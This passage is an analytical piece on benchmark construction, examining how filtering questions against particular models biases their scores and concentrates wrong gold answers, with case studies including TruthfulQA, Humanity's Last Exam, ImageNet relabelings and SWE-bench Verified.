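The retrained copies are as capable as the originals, so their gains of 12 to 19 points don't measure progress. Bartolo and colleagues treat these scores as the baseline for judging other results on the questions, and suggest writing future questions against a group of models. The retrained copies still score far below the roughly 57 to 75 percent they reach on ordinary SQuAD questions, so most of the difficulty wasn't specific to one training run.

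Their results also allow a comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, because each took the test written against the other. All of the scores below are averages for copies trained only on SQuAD:

| Questions written against | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | 74.8% | 73.2% | −1.6 points |
| BiDAF | 46.4% | 48.9% | +2.5 points |
| BERT-Large | 24.4% | 31.3% | +6.9 points |
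| RoBERTa-Large | 17.3% | 16.1% | −1.2 points |

The BiDAF questions are a fairer baseline than SQuAD because they are hard and target neither model. Against that baseline, BERT's penalty is 4.4 points and RoBERTa's is 3.7. Against SQuAD, BERT's penalty is 8.5 points and RoBERTa has none, but the BiDAF results suggest that RoBERTa is better at hard questions than its SQuAD score indicates.

Two models with almost the same overall score can therefore be a poor match if one of them does better on hard questions. The figures are also uncertain by a few points, because each test set has 1,000 questions. Bartolo and colleagues give two averages for retrained BERT on its own questions, 18.9 and 24.4 percent. Using the lower one would raise retrained BERT's penalty to 9.9 points.

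The pattern remained after the models were also trained on 30,000 of the new questions. BERT still scored lower than RoBERTa on the questions written against BERT (52.1 versus 55.1 percent) and higher on those written against RoBERTa (43.0 versus 41.6 percent). Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each type of model may have its own weaknesses.

### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered halves

A benchmark can also include its own comparison group of unfiltered questions. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that tempt people to repeat a common misconception, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" They tested each question several times on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly every time or almost every time. This left 437 filtered questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

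If the filter penalised GPT-3, GPT-3 should do worse relative to other models on the first group of questions than on the second. Lin and colleagues combine the two groups in their main results but report them separately in an appendix. The second group isn't neutral, because by the time they wrote it they had learned what kind of question GPT-3 gets wrong, so some of the penalty will have carried over. A small difference between the groups therefore would not prove that the penalty is small.

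The question matters for the best-known finding from TruthfulQA, that larger models were less truthful. Since the largest GPT-3 was the filter model, a critic could attribute this result to the filter selecting against that model. But the pattern also appeared in the GPT-Neo/J family, which took no part in the filtering. Its largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one sixty times smaller.

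That evidence is good but not conclusive. GPT-Neo/J has a similar design to GPT-3, and its larger versions may resemble the largest GPT-3 more closely than its smaller ones do. If so, questions selected against GPT-3 would lower the larger versions' scores more. Lin and colleagues consider a related possibility, that the questions exploit weaknesses of large models that have nothing to do with repeating human misconceptions. In one check, they tested models on questions with the same wording patterns but no underlying misconception, and the larger models did better. This makes odd phrasing an unlikely cause, but the filter may still have selected the misconceptions GPT-3 had learned most thoroughly.

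With a prompt that encouraged accuracy, GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, the best result of any model in the main tests, even though it was the filter model. A human participant managed 94 percent. The filter had used a different prompt, and it was lenient, since one wrong answer in several tries could be enough to keep a question.

### Leaving the filter model out of the comparison

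More recent builders have tried to show that their filters did no harm. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025), in *CaTS-Bench*, tested whether models can interpret time series, which are measurements recorded over time. They generated multiple-choice questions and removed those that one model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly. To check the result, they gave five other models a sample of 600 questions that Qwen had got right and a set that it had got wrong:

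| Model | Questions Qwen got right | Questions Qwen got wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% | 19 points |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 54% | 49% | 5 points |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% | 5 points |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the filtered questions are harder in general and not just for Qwen. The five models tested dropped by 5 to 29 points, which shows that the questions are harder in general. But Qwen wasn't among them, so the comparison can't show whether it faces an extra penalty. Its original marks don't help, because the filter fixed them at 100 percent on one set and 0 on the other. Running Qwen again on both sets would give its real drop. If that were 50 points, for example, the questions would be harder for all six models and hardest for Qwen.

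None of the other five models is close to Qwen in overall accuracy. The full set has 38,400 questions and the hard set has 7,000. If the hard set contains every question Qwen failed, Qwen answered about 82 percent of the full set correctly. Weighting the two columns in the same proportions gives the other five accuracies of about 52 to 67 percent.

The size of the drops also looks like a floor effect. All five models end up between 43 and 49 percent, and the ones that started highest fell furthest. Some question types have two options and others have four, so guessing would score between 25 and 50 percent, depending on the mix. Filtering may also have changed that mix, because it keeps more of the question types that are difficult for Qwen. Every model scored close to chance on matching a caption to a graph, so part of each drop may come from having more of those questions. Comparing scores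 within each question type would be more informative.

QwenVL, an older relative of the filter model, had the second-highest average of the seven openly downloadable models across seven types of question in the final benchmark. This is slight evidence against a heavy penalty on the whole Qwen family. But QwenVL has no published score on the unfiltered questions, so it may have started from a higher level than its rivals.

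### A filter that should raise scores

Selection can also raise a filter model's score. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. The team generated 3,350 harmful requests and gave each to five models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B. They kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of the five refused. Refusing is the safe response, so the filter tends to keep requests that these models already handle well. Any bias should raise their safety scores, so the formula should give a negative penalty.

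Liu and colleagues devote an appendix to the risk of self-filtering bias. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model that both filtered the requests and took the test. They argue that if filtering gave it an advantage, it should score higher than other Claude models. It averaged 9.06 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 9.36, and they take this as evidence against an advantage.

The argument fails because the models differ in ability. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more capable line, and Liu and colleagues found that larger models scored higher in every series they compared by size. The Claude family's average of 8.81 implies that the third Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0. Haiku is the smaller line, so the three scores are in the order one would expect without any bias, but the order would be the same if the filter had lifted Sonnet from 8.8 to 9.06. The filter may also have helped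 all three models, since they belong to one family, and comparing them with each other would not reveal this.

The comparison across families has similar weaknesses. Three models from outside the five families (Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2) averaged 6.17. Among the five families, Claude averaged 8.81, GPT 8.75, Qwen 6.27, and Gemini and DeepSeek a little under 5.7. Liu and colleagues reason that a systematic bias would have put all five families above the outside models. But the filter could raise the score of a family that is less safe to begin with and still leave it below 6.17.

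They also remove Claude and GPT and find that the remaining filter families average 5.96. This again selects on the result, because they drop the two highest-scoring families after seeing the scores. Across all five filter families, models score 1.1 points higher on average than the outside models, with an interval from 0.03 to 2.11. With only three outside models, the data are compatible with an advantage anywhere from almost zero to large.

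A different test in the same appendix is better designed. Language models also wrote the benchmark's conversations, so Liu and colleagues checked whether models score higher on conversations written by their own family. They subtracted each model's and each question's average score to remove differences in ability and difficulty. Gemini and Qwen showed no clear effect, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations Claude had written. This addresses the concern about who wrote the questions but doesn't test whether filtering them introduced bias.

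There are two reasons to expect the filter's effect to be modest. A request passed the filter if at least two of the five models refused it, so the benchmark kept many requests that Sonnet hadn't refused. The benchmark also spreads each remaining request over a conversation that starts innocently and gradually becomes harmful, and a model that refuses a blunt request may not refuse the disguised version.

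The direct test would be to build conversations from some of the 1,415 discarded requests and run Sonnet 4 and several outside models on conversations from both the kept and discarded requests. If Sonnet's advantage over the others is larger on the kept requests, the difference is the filter's contribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a remaining effect and recommend using people or unrelated models to check the requests.

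### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has scores for models that screened its questions and for models that didn't. Four models screened every submission: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For questions without an image, o1-mini and o1-preview took part too. Phan and colleagues later tested the first four, along with four models that had played no part in the screening. Two of those could not read images, so the fairest comparison uses only the text questions:

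| Model | Screened submissions? | Reasoning model? | Score on text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | no | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | no | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | no | 4.6% |
| Grok 2 | no | no | 3.2% |
| o1 | yes | yes | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no, but same family as Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | yes | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | no, but same family as o1 | yes | 13.4% |

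The four screening models average 4.8 percent, about 3 points below the other four, which average 7.9 percent. Screening may not explain the whole gap, because only one of the screening models is a reasoning model, compared with three of the others. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, do better on this test whether or not they screened it.

Most of the gap disappears when reasoning and non-reasoning models are compared separately. Grok 2, the only outside model without reasoning, scores lower than two of the three non-reasoning screening models. DeepSeek-R1, the only outside reasoning model, scores 0.7 points higher than o1, which is within the margin of error for about 2,150 questions.

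The strongest evidence for a penalty is that o3-mini, which comes from the same developer as o1, beats it by 5.6 points. But its lead is concentrated in a few subjects. It scores 18.6 percent in maths against o1's 7.4, and 15.3 percent in physics against 6.9, while o1 leads in the humanities by 8.8 to 5.2. If screening had lowered o1's scores in every subject, o3-mini should lead in almost all of them, so the pattern fits a model that is just better at maths and physics.

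There may still be a penalty. With scores this close to the floor, it could lower a model's score by only a few points, which would be hard to detect with these tests. The way people wrote the questions also gives some reason to expect one. Before submitting a question, contributors could see whether the models had failed it, and a $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best questions. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of answer options. This process is closer to the one in *Beat the AI* than to filtering a fixed pool, because contributors could adjust a question until those particular models failed.

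Scores from newer models can't settle the issue. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, and a model at that level is far too strong to compare with GPT-4o or o1. They also planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, whose scores would not be directly comparable with those on the original 2,500 questions. The calculation needs full-pool scores, but results are missing for the submissions that the screening models solved. Running Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on a random sample of these rejected questions, alongside fresh runs of GPT-4o and o1, would supply them.

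## Telling hard questions from broken ones

Broken questions lower every model's score, so comparing a filter model with outside models doesn't reveal them. Someone has to check the answers directly, and a short formula gives a rough estimate of how many will be bad.

### How the broken share grows

Let π be the share of questions in the pool that are broken, c the share of those broken questions that survive the filter, and f the share of all questions that survive. In a pool of N questions, πN are broken and πcN of these survive, out of fN survivors in total. The broken share of the survivors is therefore:

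θ = πc ÷ f

The filter raises the broken share whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever broken questions survive more often than questions in general. In the invented pool, π is 5 percent and c is 1 because every broken question survives. The formula gives the same shares as before, 16.7 percent after one failure (0.05 ÷ 0.30) and 34.0 percent after four (0.05 ÷ 0.147). After ten failures, the share would be 45 percent.

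The same figure limits what any model can score. On the four-failure subset, a model that answered every sound question correctly would get 66 percent.

In practice c is usually below 1. Suppose 25 of the 50 broken questions are ambiguous, and the filter model picks the intended reading half the time. It then fails all four attempts on fewer than two of those 25, so c falls to 0.53 and the broken share to 21.5 percent. A question with a wrong gold answer can also drop out if the filter model makes the same mistake.

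### Wrong labels among the images that classifiers fail

To measure θ, a researcher needs a pool in which people have already found the wrong answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses one from image recognition. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels as its gold answer. Two teams have had people relabel all the photographs. For ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and the 11.1 percent of labels that match nothing in the boxes count as wrong. For ReaL, people accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed, and 15.7 percent of the original labels count as wrong. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for 86 percent of the images.

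Guo ran 103 image classifiers, programs that pick a label for a photograph, and used them as filter models. The main results come from 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels:

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them (ReImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier (ResNet-50) fails | 24% | 28% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 4% | 61% |

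Under ReaL, the last figure is 69 percent. Another 26 percent of the images that all 66 classifiers failed have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11 percent have a correct label and a single labelled object, and these are the images a difficulty filter is supposed to find.

The published counts imply that about 21 percent of the wrongly labelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with 1.6 percent of the correctly labelled ones. So c was far below 1. At least one classifier matched the wrong label on each of the other 79 percent, perhaps because the classifiers learned from labels with similar mistakes. The share of wrongly labelled images still rose more than fivefold, because the filter removed a larger share of the correctly labelled ones.

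Guo found that the broken share depended mainly on how many images survived, whether a filter became stricter by adding classifiers or by showing each classifier more cropped views of the photograph. One curve described 462 such filters with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

c ≈ 1.30 × f^0.53, and therefore θ ≈ 1.30 × π ÷ f^0.47

Each time the number of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels is multiplied by about 1.4 (2 to the power 0.47). Separate fits give a factor of 1.34 for adding classifiers and 1.49 for adding views. Under ReaL, the factor for all the filters together is lower, at 1.24.

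On this curve, if 5 percent of the questions in a pool are broken and the filter keeps 14.7 percent of the pool, 16 percent of the kept questions are broken. The share is 34 percent in the invented pool because the filter keeps all of its broken questions.

A follow-up test compared the strictest filter with a simple method for finding label errors, which ranks images by the probability the classifiers assign to the official label. Of the images the filter kept, 61 percent had wrong labels. Of the same number of images with the lowest probabilities, 58 percent did, and the two sets shared 77 percent of their images. People who look for label errors use such a ranking to decide which images to correct or discard, so a benchmark builder who applies a strict difficulty filter keeps mostly the same images that they would flag.

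### Where the curve fits and where it misses

Guo then applied the curve, without refitting it, to other filters and other pools. For two groups of classifiers that had played no part in the fit, its average error was 2.4 points. The results were more mixed for the rules behind published benchmarks and for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet:

| Filter | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
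|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: ten crops, only 200 labels allowed | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, one classifier fails | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The first three rows use published rules to filter ImageNet's own photographs, so they test new filters on a familiar pool. The ImageNet-V2 rows are a harder test, and the curve is much too low for strict filters in those rows.

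It was also too low on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories where only 0.8 percent of the labels are wrong. The strictest filters built from the most accurate classifiers kept 13 to 36 pictures, about half of them mislabelled. Guo suggests that these classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labelled picture. The best one got only 0.8 percent of the test set wrong. If a model is almost perfect on a pool, most of its recorded failures will come from wrong gold answers. Benchmark builders who run a very strong language model over an easy pool should expect the same problem.

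The prediction's large error for ImageNet-A's rule has a different cause. The classifier could choose from only 200 labels, so it couldn't confuse an object with anything in the other 800 categories. It therefore matched the given label more often, by about the same amount for correctly and wrongly labelled images. In the formula, c and f fell together and θ barely moved, although the filter looked much stricter. With all 1,000 labels allowed, 28 percent of the surviving images had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction. A multiple-choice format restricts answers in a similar way, so a low survival rate alone is weak evidence of the share of broken questions.

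### Questions on which people disagree

Guo also tested VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, with ten human answers per question. The most common answer is the official one, and Guo calls it disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. Among 50,000 questions, 19 percent had a disputed answer. The share was typically 44 percent among questions that a given vision-language model failed, and 66 percent among those that all six models failed. The curve from ImageNet predicted these shares with an average error of 1.6 percentage points.

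One question that survived the filtering is "What is this man doing?" The official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Others wrote "science", "examining" and "fixing something". One of the models answered "Examining specimen" and was marked wrong.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of questions. People almost never dispute yes-or-no answers, and the filter removes many of those questions because models get them right. But the mix can't explain the whole rise, because the disputed share also rose among open-ended questions, from 34 percent to 79 percent when all six models failed. Disputed answers aren't necessarily wrong. The filter required an exact match with the official answer, which penalises reasonable alternatives. When Guo counted any answer that at least three people gave as correct, the curve's average error rose to 7.9 points.

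### Benchmarks that cleaned up after filtering

Two filtered benchmarks showed no increase in bad answers. One of them, AdVQA, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2, 10.5 percent against 19.2 percent. Guo had expected more, because people wrote AdVQA's questions about pictures to fool a model. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to two more people, with a third to break ties, and kept it only if at least two judged that the picture was enough to answer it. This check probably removed the ambiguous questions, but Guo proposed that explanation after seeing the result, and AdVQA and VQA v2 also differ in their pictures and questions.

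ImageNet-A's builders had people pick out clear photographs of single objects after the filter had run. One annotator, who saw no model answers, later judged 200 of the released images for Guo. Of the 140 the annotator could decide, 10 percent had a wrong label, about the same as ImageNet's 11.1 percent. This is weaker evidence because the rate would be 37 percent if all 60 undecided images were wrong, and because ImageNet's error rate for the same 200 categories is only 6.5 percent.

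Cleaning a benchmark can still leave many wrong labels in place. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were noisy. Guo matched about half of the benchmark to relabelled ImageNet photographs and found that none of the accepted answers was correct for 32 percent of the matched images.

Correcting the labels changed scores less than you might expect from that number. If graders accept the new labels alongside the old ones, the best classifier's score rises from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. If they accept only labels for objects that are in the picture, its score on images that contain any ImageNet object rises from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The classifier gains credit on some images but loses it on others where it had matched a wrong label. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

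CLIP ViT-L/14, the model used to filter ImageNet-Hard, ranked last of the 103 models on the original labels and 101st with the new labels added. On ordinary ImageNet it scores 75.5 percent, while the weakest classifier scores 56.5. Its low rank therefore comes mainly from the selection rule rather than from wrong labels, which also lowered the other models' scores.

Guo also built a small hard subset with checked labels. 36 other models averaged 22 percent accuracy on the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. Both relabelings confirmed that 444 of these photographs show only the labelled object, and the models averaged 44 percent on those. They average 79 percent on the full set, so the confirmed photographs are still hard. Removing wrong labels doesn't explain the whole rise from 22 to 44 percent, because the check also removed photographs of several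 objects.

All of this evidence is about vision. Language models write their own answers, differ more in how they learned the task, and have graders with different faults, so the factor of 1.4 is not a sound basis for estimating errors in a text benchmark. Guo was still preparing a companion study of text benchmarks in November 2026. The closest result for text is from Phang and colleagues, who found that people agreed less on the questions that survived stronger filters.

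### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to write questions that leading models failed, so a question could easily qualify if its contributor was mistaken about the answer. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human review and AI-backed analysis to compare the answers with published research. FutureHouse found about 29 percent incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

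Phan and colleagues revised their paper after the audit and reported a figure of 18 percent from their own checks. The gap between 18 and 29 percent is unsurprising, because "misleading" is a wider category than "wrong" and an answer can conflict with one published paper and agree with another. Either figure is high for a benchmark on which researchers once considered a gain of a few points important.

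The most thorough audit covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, worked in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also tried each question eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.
2. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge to decide.

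One corrected question describes a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the corrected answer is the midbrain, where that nerve begins. Another correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it, and the question asked for the acceptance rate if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because hardware rounding makes the two runs differ. The revised answer of exactly 1 is right in theory, but the original describes what real hardware does.

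The 668 accepted questions don't imply that the other 73 percent are broken. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which no grader uses. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text questions and separately on those whose wording or gold answer had changed:

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
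|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These scores give a rough estimate of how many questions changed. If a model's gain on the full set comes only from the changed questions, dividing it by the model's gain on those questions gives their share of the set. That share is 26 percent for five of the seven models, and 24 and 29 percent for the other two. Some of the edits only repaired notation, so fewer than 26 percent of the questions may have been broken. But the 689 uncertain questions probably contain more bad answers.

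No model overtakes another on the full set, though some gaps narrow. GPT-5.2 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points on the original version and by 4.9 on the corrected one. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moves from third place to first.

After correction, the changed questions are also easier than the others. Grok 4.1 gets 43 percent of them right but only about 24 percent of the unchanged ones (calculated from the 26 percent share). One would expect this gap if many of the changed questions had got past the screening models because their original answers were wrong, not because the questions were hard.

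Another explanation is that the new answers may lean towards the answers models tend to give, because models helped to find the errors and proposed corrections. Zhai and colleagues gave human experts the final decision, but those experts could see the models' evidence. The team, from Alibaba, doesn't seem to have favoured its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the others. A better check would be to give a sample of the revised questions to experts who have seen neither the old answers nor any model's answers.

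### Coding tasks with faulty tests

In coding benchmarks, a faulty test has the same effect as a wrong gold answer. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, and the grader runs tests on the model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4 percent of these tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details of one solution and so rejected other working code.

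That is 82 tasks, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark. The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks on which o3 struggled, not to all 500. OpenAI did not audit a matching sample of the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those probably have fewer flaws, but a model trained on the original fix could pass even an unfair test, and OpenAI found signs that models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing it, so the audit produced no corrected scores or rankings.

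The audits of Humanity's Last Exam have the same gap, because none of them examined submissions that the screening models had answered correctly. The audits show that many surviving questions are bad, but not how much the filter contributed to this.

### When most models agree on the wrong answer

A gold answer can be right even when most models agree on a different one, so agreement among models can't reliably settle doubtful cases. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem where this happened.

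One benchmark has 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, which models answer by writing a program. Sixteen model setups attempted each problem three times, giving 48 results per problem. One problem concerns the effect of the Earth's rotation on gravity. In 27 of the 48 runs, the answer was 0.345 percent, exactly half the gold answer of 0.69 percent. The models had treated the Earth as a rigid sphere, whereas the intended calculation allows for the way rotation changes its shape. Only eight runs gave the right value. The problem's text also includes a figure of 0.7, which supports the gold answer. If a majority vote had decided the answer, the benchmark would have marked the eight correct runs wrong.

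Ran and colleagues didn't assume that the problems with the lowest scores showed the limits of models. They first required each one to pass three tests:

1. **The correct values aren't hidden in the model's output.** They looked for the gold answers in a different order, with the opposite sign or in another unit, any of which would point to a grading fault.
2. **The gold answer can be reached independently,** either by a direct derivation or because several of the strongest models arrive at it.
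3. **The disagreement doesn't come from interpretation.** A second reasonable reading of the question, or different published formulas for the same data, rules a problem out.

Only three of the 11 listed candidates passed. One was excluded because a key value was off by 6.5 percent when the grader allowed 5, and two others because models returned more quantities than the answer key contained. The problem with the fewest correct runs, 2 of 48, was also excluded. It concerns how pollution spreads on an overcast night, and its gold answer depends on one of several published formulas fitted to the same charts. An excluded problem may not be broken, but its low score is poor evidence about the models. Still, excluding eight of the 11 is striking for a benchmark in which an expert had rederived every answer.

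Repairs moved three more problems out of the low-scoring group. In one, the answer key contained two identical concentrations, and the grader compared a correct acidity value with a concentration. After the repairs, 34 to 39 of the 48 runs passed each of the three problems.

The wrong answers to the three problems that passed the tests followed different patterns. One was the gravity problem. On the second, 21 runs dropped the same term from a formula and got an answer 5.5 percent too low. On the third, wrong answers ranged over 41 orders of magnitude and no non-zero value appeared twice. Scattered answers like these at least don't suggest a different gold answer, whereas agreement on one value is a good reason to recheck the key. That check has to rely on a derivation or a reliable source, because agreement alone would have made the gravity problem look just like a question with a wrong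 answer in the key.

The second test has a weakness for the same reason. A gold answer passes if several strong models reach it, so a wrong gold answer could pass if the models make the same mistake. Ran and colleagues reduce this risk by using the textbook's printed answer wherever there is one.

### Auditing the survivors

The most direct way to find out whether a filter has collected broken questions is to compare the questions it kept with those it rejected:

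1. Draw a random sample of survivors and an equally large random sample of rejected questions. Shuffle them together, so that the reviewers can't tell which is which.
2. Have experts answer each question without seeing the gold answer or any model's answer. Let them mark a question as ambiguous or say that they can't decide.
3. Compare their answers with the gold answers. Where they differ, give both to a second expert without saying which is which, and ask for a derivation or a source.
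4. Run an accepted answer through the grader, written in a few different ways, to find faults in the grading.
5. Calculate the error rate in each sample, once with the undecided questions counted as sound and once with them counted as broken.

In the invented pool with a one-failure filter, a sample of 100 survivors would contain about 17 broken questions, and a sample of 100 rejected questions would contain none. The first figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If e_s is the share of survivors that are broken, e_r is the share of rejected questions that are broken, and f is the share of the pool that survives, the pool's error rate is π = f × e_s + (1 − f) × e_r. The share of broken questions that survived is c = f × e_s ÷ π.

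A sample of rejected questions is needed to tell whether the filter contributed to the errors. If the kept and rejected samples both have an error rate of 17 percent, the questions were badly written to begin with and a gentler filter won't help. If the rate is 17 percent in the kept sample and 1 percent in the rejected one, the filter has concentrated the errors.

Experts make mistakes too, and probably make more of them on hard questions, which would exaggerate the difference. Suppose they give a wrong answer to 10 percent of the sound questions. They would then disagree with the gold answer on 25 percent of the survivors in the invented pool, when only 16.7 percent are broken. Mixing in control questions whose answers are certain allows a correction:

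corrected rate = (observed rate − false alarms) ÷ (1 − false alarms − misses)

The false alarm rate is the share of sound control questions that experts call broken, and the miss rate is the share of broken controls that they accept. If experts call 25 percent of the surviving questions broken, with a 10 percent false alarm rate and no misses, the corrected share is 16.7 percent. The controls need to be about as hard as the surviving questions, or the correction will be too small. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 41 percent of the part of ImageNet-Hard that didn't come from ImageNet. The same annotator had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels among the controls and raised no false alarms, so the corrected figure is 57 percent. Because there were so few controls, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 40 to 90 percent.

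Using models instead of experts would be cheaper, but Guo's results are a reason for caution. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the same kinds of images, and an image counted as mislabelled only if both models judged it mislabelled. They detected 68 percent of the wrong labels on filtered ImageNet photographs, but only one of the 14 that the annotator had found on ImageNet-A. A builder who relied on the models for ImageNet-A would have reported an error rate of 4 percent, less than half the annotator's figure.

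## Building and reporting a hard subset

Before picking filter models, a benchmark builder has to decide whether a very low score at launch is worth having. Builders disagree about this.

### The argument over low launch scores

One argument for very hard benchmarks is that benchmarks quickly stop being useful. In Epoch AI's recorded discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most last for months, and really good ones for a year or two. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, says on Hacker News (as ofirpress) that SWE-bench Verified is now saturated at 93.9 percent.

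Press recommends making initial scores as low as possible. In a guide that Chen quotes in *State of Benchmarks*, Press tells builders to imagine systems "achieving -200% at launch", meaning that the questions are so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a benchmark should stay useful for longer.

Press (2026) also argues that scores of about 0 percent at launch show that models haven't memorised the answers, even when the benchmark uses public data. The argument is fair if nobody chose the questions by looking at model failures. It fails after a difficulty filter, because the filter removes questions a model answered from memory along with those it worked out. The model used for filtering would score near zero at launch however much of the original pool it had memorised.

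A score of zero may not last long either. ProgramBench, which tests models on whole programs, launched with every frontier model at 0 percent. In an interview Snorkel AI published the week after the launch, the interviewer noted that a GPT model had already scored above zero.

Goel objects to filtering for a low launch score because of the rebound it causes. Such filtering also makes progress hard to interpret if the builder doesn't know what separates the kept questions from the discarded ones. Goel prefers scores that stay low after people start optimising for the benchmark. Builders can test for this by tuning prompts or training a small model on similar questions, then reading the output for shortcuts. One such test showed that models could answer at least half of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark about images, without the images.

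Like Press, Goel wants hard benchmarks, and he credits Press's guide with recommending protection against shortcuts, though in a section of extra guidelines that few people seem to remember. Neither argument gives a builder a reason to value the filter model's score at launch, which the selection rule largely determines in advance. Filtering is worthwhile only if the remaining questions separate models better or cost less to run.

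### What filtering achieved in MMGist

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, measured both benefits. They pooled 23,250 questions about images from 18 benchmarks and cut them in three stages:

1. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times without seeing the image. The researchers removed questions with an average accuracy above 50 percent, or above 80 percent for yes-or-no questions. This took out 9,465.
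2. Twelve models answered the rest eight times each, with the image. Questions with an average accuracy above 90 percent went too, another 4,954.
3. Five rules flagged suspicious questions, such as those that every model failed. Five models judged each flagged question, saw one another's verdicts and judged again. Human experts reviewed every question that at least three of the models had called faulty, and removed 1,569.

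The researchers then compared 27 models on the full pool and on what was left. The averages and standard deviations below follow from their published scores:

| | Full pool | MMGist |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 23,250 | 7,262 |
| Average score | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| Gap between the top five and bottom five models | 26.9 points | 32.3 points |
| Standard deviation of the 27 scores | 9.6 points | 11.5 points |

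The average fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking barely changed. The rank correlation was 0.98, and 21 of the 27 models moved by at most one place.

Yuan and colleagues report that MMGist separates models 78 percent better. Their measure is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the average, so it rises when the average falls, even if the spread stays the same. The spread grew by only a fifth. A smaller test also has more sampling noise. If each score is treated as a simple percentage, the spread between models is about 30 times the sampling error on the full pool and 20 times on MMGist. It would be about 17 times on a random 7,262 questions from the pool. Filtering therefore separated models somewhat better than a random cut of the same size, but most of the saving came from asking fewer questions.

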